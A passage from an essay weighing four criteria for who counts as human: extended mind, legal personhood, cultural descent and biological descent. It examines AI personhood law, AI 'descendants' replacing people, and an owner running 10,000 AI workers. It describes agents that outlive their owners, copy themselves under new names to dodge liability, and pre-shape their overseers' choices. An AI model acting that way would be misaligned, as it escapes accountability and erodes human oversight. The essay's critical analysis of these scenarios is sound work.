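|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | Without the AI, the person's usual ways of thinking stay the same | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI reliably helps, but the person supplies the goals and judgement | Common today |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Each side's next step regularly depends on the other's, in a lasting routine | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make what the pair does next depend on their history | Possible in agents and workflows |
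| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly maintain and revise representations of events, and use them across many areas of thought | Not established |

The top level requires much more than dependence. A driver who cannot find her way without a navigation system may still be using it only as a scaffold. To show the top level, researchers would need evidence that person and system reshape each other. For example, when a woman remembers a new detail of a family quarrel, her assistant's record would change, and what the assistant later retrieves would reorganise her memory and reasoning. The changes would also have to affect her plans and feelings, and she would still have to be able to correct the record. Shi judges that nobody has demonstrated such integration. He acknowledges that his criterion is a theoretical choice, so someone with another theory of mind could draw the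 line lower.

If an AI system were part of someone's mind, a company that changed the system would also be changing the person. Clark and Chalmers foresaw that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that a company needs a good reason to disrupt a system people actively reason with, even if that system only supports their thinking. This position is more practical because it protects users without requiring anyone to settle whether the system is part of their minds. Users who lost GPT-4o without notice in August 2025 could have made this argument.

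Extending a mind enlarges an existing person without creating a new one. Otto's notebook may be part of Otto, but nobody has a moral obligation to the notebook for its own sake.

### Persons by law

Legal systems routinely grant personhood to things that cannot think. A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued, and people can find it through its registration and headquarters. If a ship causes damage and its owners are abroad or hiding behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people without claiming that it is conscious.

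In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues draw on these cases to argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately. For instance, a court could penalise an AI system that had no right to vote. They think it more useful to ask which obligations suit which systems than whether AI systems are really persons. They cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that rights would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, but their own proposals differ from it.

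Their hardest case is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Under their proposal, a court could seize the agent's money or stop its software. Governments could also require agents to hold money or insurance in advance. The model for this is the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners gave slaves to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund.

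Leibo and colleagues argue that it would not be enough to require every AI system to have a human or corporate owner, or a guardian who must act for the system's benefit, because owners and guardians can die, hide or plead that they could not have foreseen what the system did. That is a good argument for making the system itself liable as a fallback, but this could also give owners a way to avoid blame. Suppose an owner takes £10 million in profit from an agent, leaves £1 million in its fund and disappears from the records. If the agent then causes £50 million of damage, its victims can recover only the £1 million in the fund, a fiftieth of their losses. The agent could also copy itself under a new name, which is why Leibo and colleagues want registration systems that track where agents come from.

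Some American lawmakers want to rule out AI personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from owning property, managing bank accounts, running companies or marrying. The human owners or developers of an AI system would be responsible for any harm it caused, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard filed a similar bill before the 2026 session, partly to stop companies from shifting blame onto AI. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists five other states where lawmakers had passed or proposed such legislation. Idaho's ban became law in 2022 and Utah's in 2024.

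New York has instead regulated how companion chatbots present themselves to children, without addressing their legal status. A law its governor signed on 28 October 2026 forbids a companion chatbot to lead anyone under 18 to believe that it "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions", as Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports. The law takes effect on 1 January, and developers who break it could have to pay damages or shut the chatbot down, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

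The New York law matters because communities can accept something as a member before any law recognises it. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and promotions to their Packbot robots and sometimes risked their lives for them, though they knew the robots could not suffer. Leibo and colleagues also describe an online forum for people with AI partners, where a model's retirement can feel like a death. They expect such attachments to produce demands for AI rights.

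Developers can design AI systems to strengthen these attachments, and they have commercial reasons to do so. Selection therefore partly shapes who counts as "us", a category people might use to help judge that same selection.

Widening membership could also lower the standing of some people. Leibo and colleagues imagine a market in which rich AI systems buy digital credentials that prove someone is human. Poor people would be the most likely to sell theirs, so others might doubt whether any poor person they met online was human.

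### AI systems as descendants

Moravec gave the idea of cultural descent its best-known name in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to grow out of human culture, surpass people and eventually take over from them, much as children take over from their parents. The economist Robin Hanson also regards advanced AI systems as descendants. He argues that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, since our biological descendants may also hold values that would horrify us.

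*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Companies train these models on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human values and habits. Estep compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during their lives. Companies also protect their models, find them computing power and improve them. Estep expects the models to gradually take over these jobs, and he compares the relationship to that between parents and maturing children.

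The comparison is partly right. A language model gets its knowledge from human writing, so its link to people is much more direct than a river's or a ship's. But human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, so learning from it does not ensure that a model will treat people well. Parents also usually hope that their children will have good lives, and nobody knows whether an AI system has a life that can go well or badly. If AI systems feel nothing, a world containing only them would have nobody to enjoy what people had left behind.

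Replacement could be a loss even if the successors were conscious and kind. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without people. He thought it reasonable for people to take their own side. Replacing people all at once would also differ from the way children succeed their parents, because generations overlap and parents can grow old among their children. Preserving records of human life might not make up for the loss, just as a couple whose children had died would find little comfort in a library having kept the family's letters.

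Hanson is right that biological descent does not guarantee that human values will last. People in 10,000 years might seem stranger to us than some AI systems would. This is a good reason to care about the values of any successors, but it does not make the deaths or impoverishment of people alive today less important.

### Truth by redefinition

If cultural descent is enough to make something human, the claim that selection favours integration with humanity could become true by definition. Suppose AI systems trained on human culture displace people until the last person dies. Humanity would be biologically extinct, but someone who counts cultural descendants as human could still say that selection had favoured integration, because the remaining AI systems work very closely with each other.

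The same thing can happen less dramatically. Suppose a country has 10 million people and 10 million AI agents, and fifty years later it has 1 million people and 99 million agents. If the population includes only people, it has fallen by 90%. If it also includes AI agents, it has grown fivefold, from 20 million to 100 million. Both descriptions fit the same facts and differ only in whether they count the agents.

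Estep's article has a milder version of this problem. He calls human-AI merger "a present reality" because language models reflect human thought, and then recommends further merger to protect people from extinction and irrelevance. But a model trained on human writing could outlast all the people who produced that writing. A merger that protected people would have to include living people, and Estep's hybrids need not resemble biological humans. The existence of language models is therefore not evidence that this protective merger has begun.

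People sometimes have good reasons to widen a concept. Clark and Chalmers accept that their use of "belief" may depart from ordinary usage, but argue that it explains Otto's walk to the museum in the same simple way as Inga's. Their claim that Otto believes what is in his notebook can also fail, since they would be less willing to make it if he often ignored the notebook. The widest meaning of "human" has neither advantage, because it does not help explain which AI systems spread and it counts almost any outcome as success.

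A definition of "human" can also be too narrow. If it excluded anyone with an AI implant, humans would count as extinct once everyone had one, even if nobody had died.

One can avoid both mistakes by defining "people" before asking what selection favours, and by saying which outcomes would count against the claim. Defining people by descent works best for this purpose, as long as the definition includes people whose minds extend into tools, because the original worry was about what would happen to them. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, those interests should be assessed separately, since adding them to the same total could hide what happens to people.

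### One owner and ten thousand AI workers

Consider a company that once had 500 employees and now has one human owner and 10,000 AI workers.

| Criterion | Who or what counts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | The owner | Only she has human parents |
| Extended mind | The owner, perhaps with an assistant or two as parts of her mind | She cannot know or use most of what the AI workers produce |
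| Legal membership | The owner and the company | In law, the AI workers are property |
| Cultural descent | The owner and all 10,000 AI workers | The AI workers learned from human writing |

The owner's mind cannot extend to the whole workforce in the way that Otto's extends to his notebook. If each AI worker asked her one question a day and each answer took a minute, she would need about 167 hours a day. She might rely on one assistant as Clark and Chalmers imagine someone relying on a secretary, but she would not know about most of the work.

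The company has grown from 501 members of humanity to 10,001 if we count by cultural descent, but shrunk from 501 to one if we count by biological descent. Neither number measures who benefits. If the company makes £50 million a year, the owner receives all of it, customers may get lower prices, and the former employees receive nothing. The AI workers gain more copies if the company grows, but that is good for them only if anything can be good for them. If the 500 former employees owned the company equally, each would receive £100,000 a year from the same work by the same AI workers.

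The owner has legal control of the company and can sell it, switch off its AI workers or limit how much each may spend. But the AI workers make nearly all the daily decisions and may also prepare the options she chooses from. A law like Ohio's bill would keep people in the executive posts and make the owner or the developers liable for harm. That would give her a strong reason to set limits, but she still would not have time to check everything.

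After her death, the company would still be a legal person, and her heirs would own it. If she left it to a foundation whose only purpose was to keep it running, the company could spend its profits on more AI workers indefinitely. If cultural descent is what makes someone one of us, it would still employ 10,000 of us, even if no living person received any of its profits.
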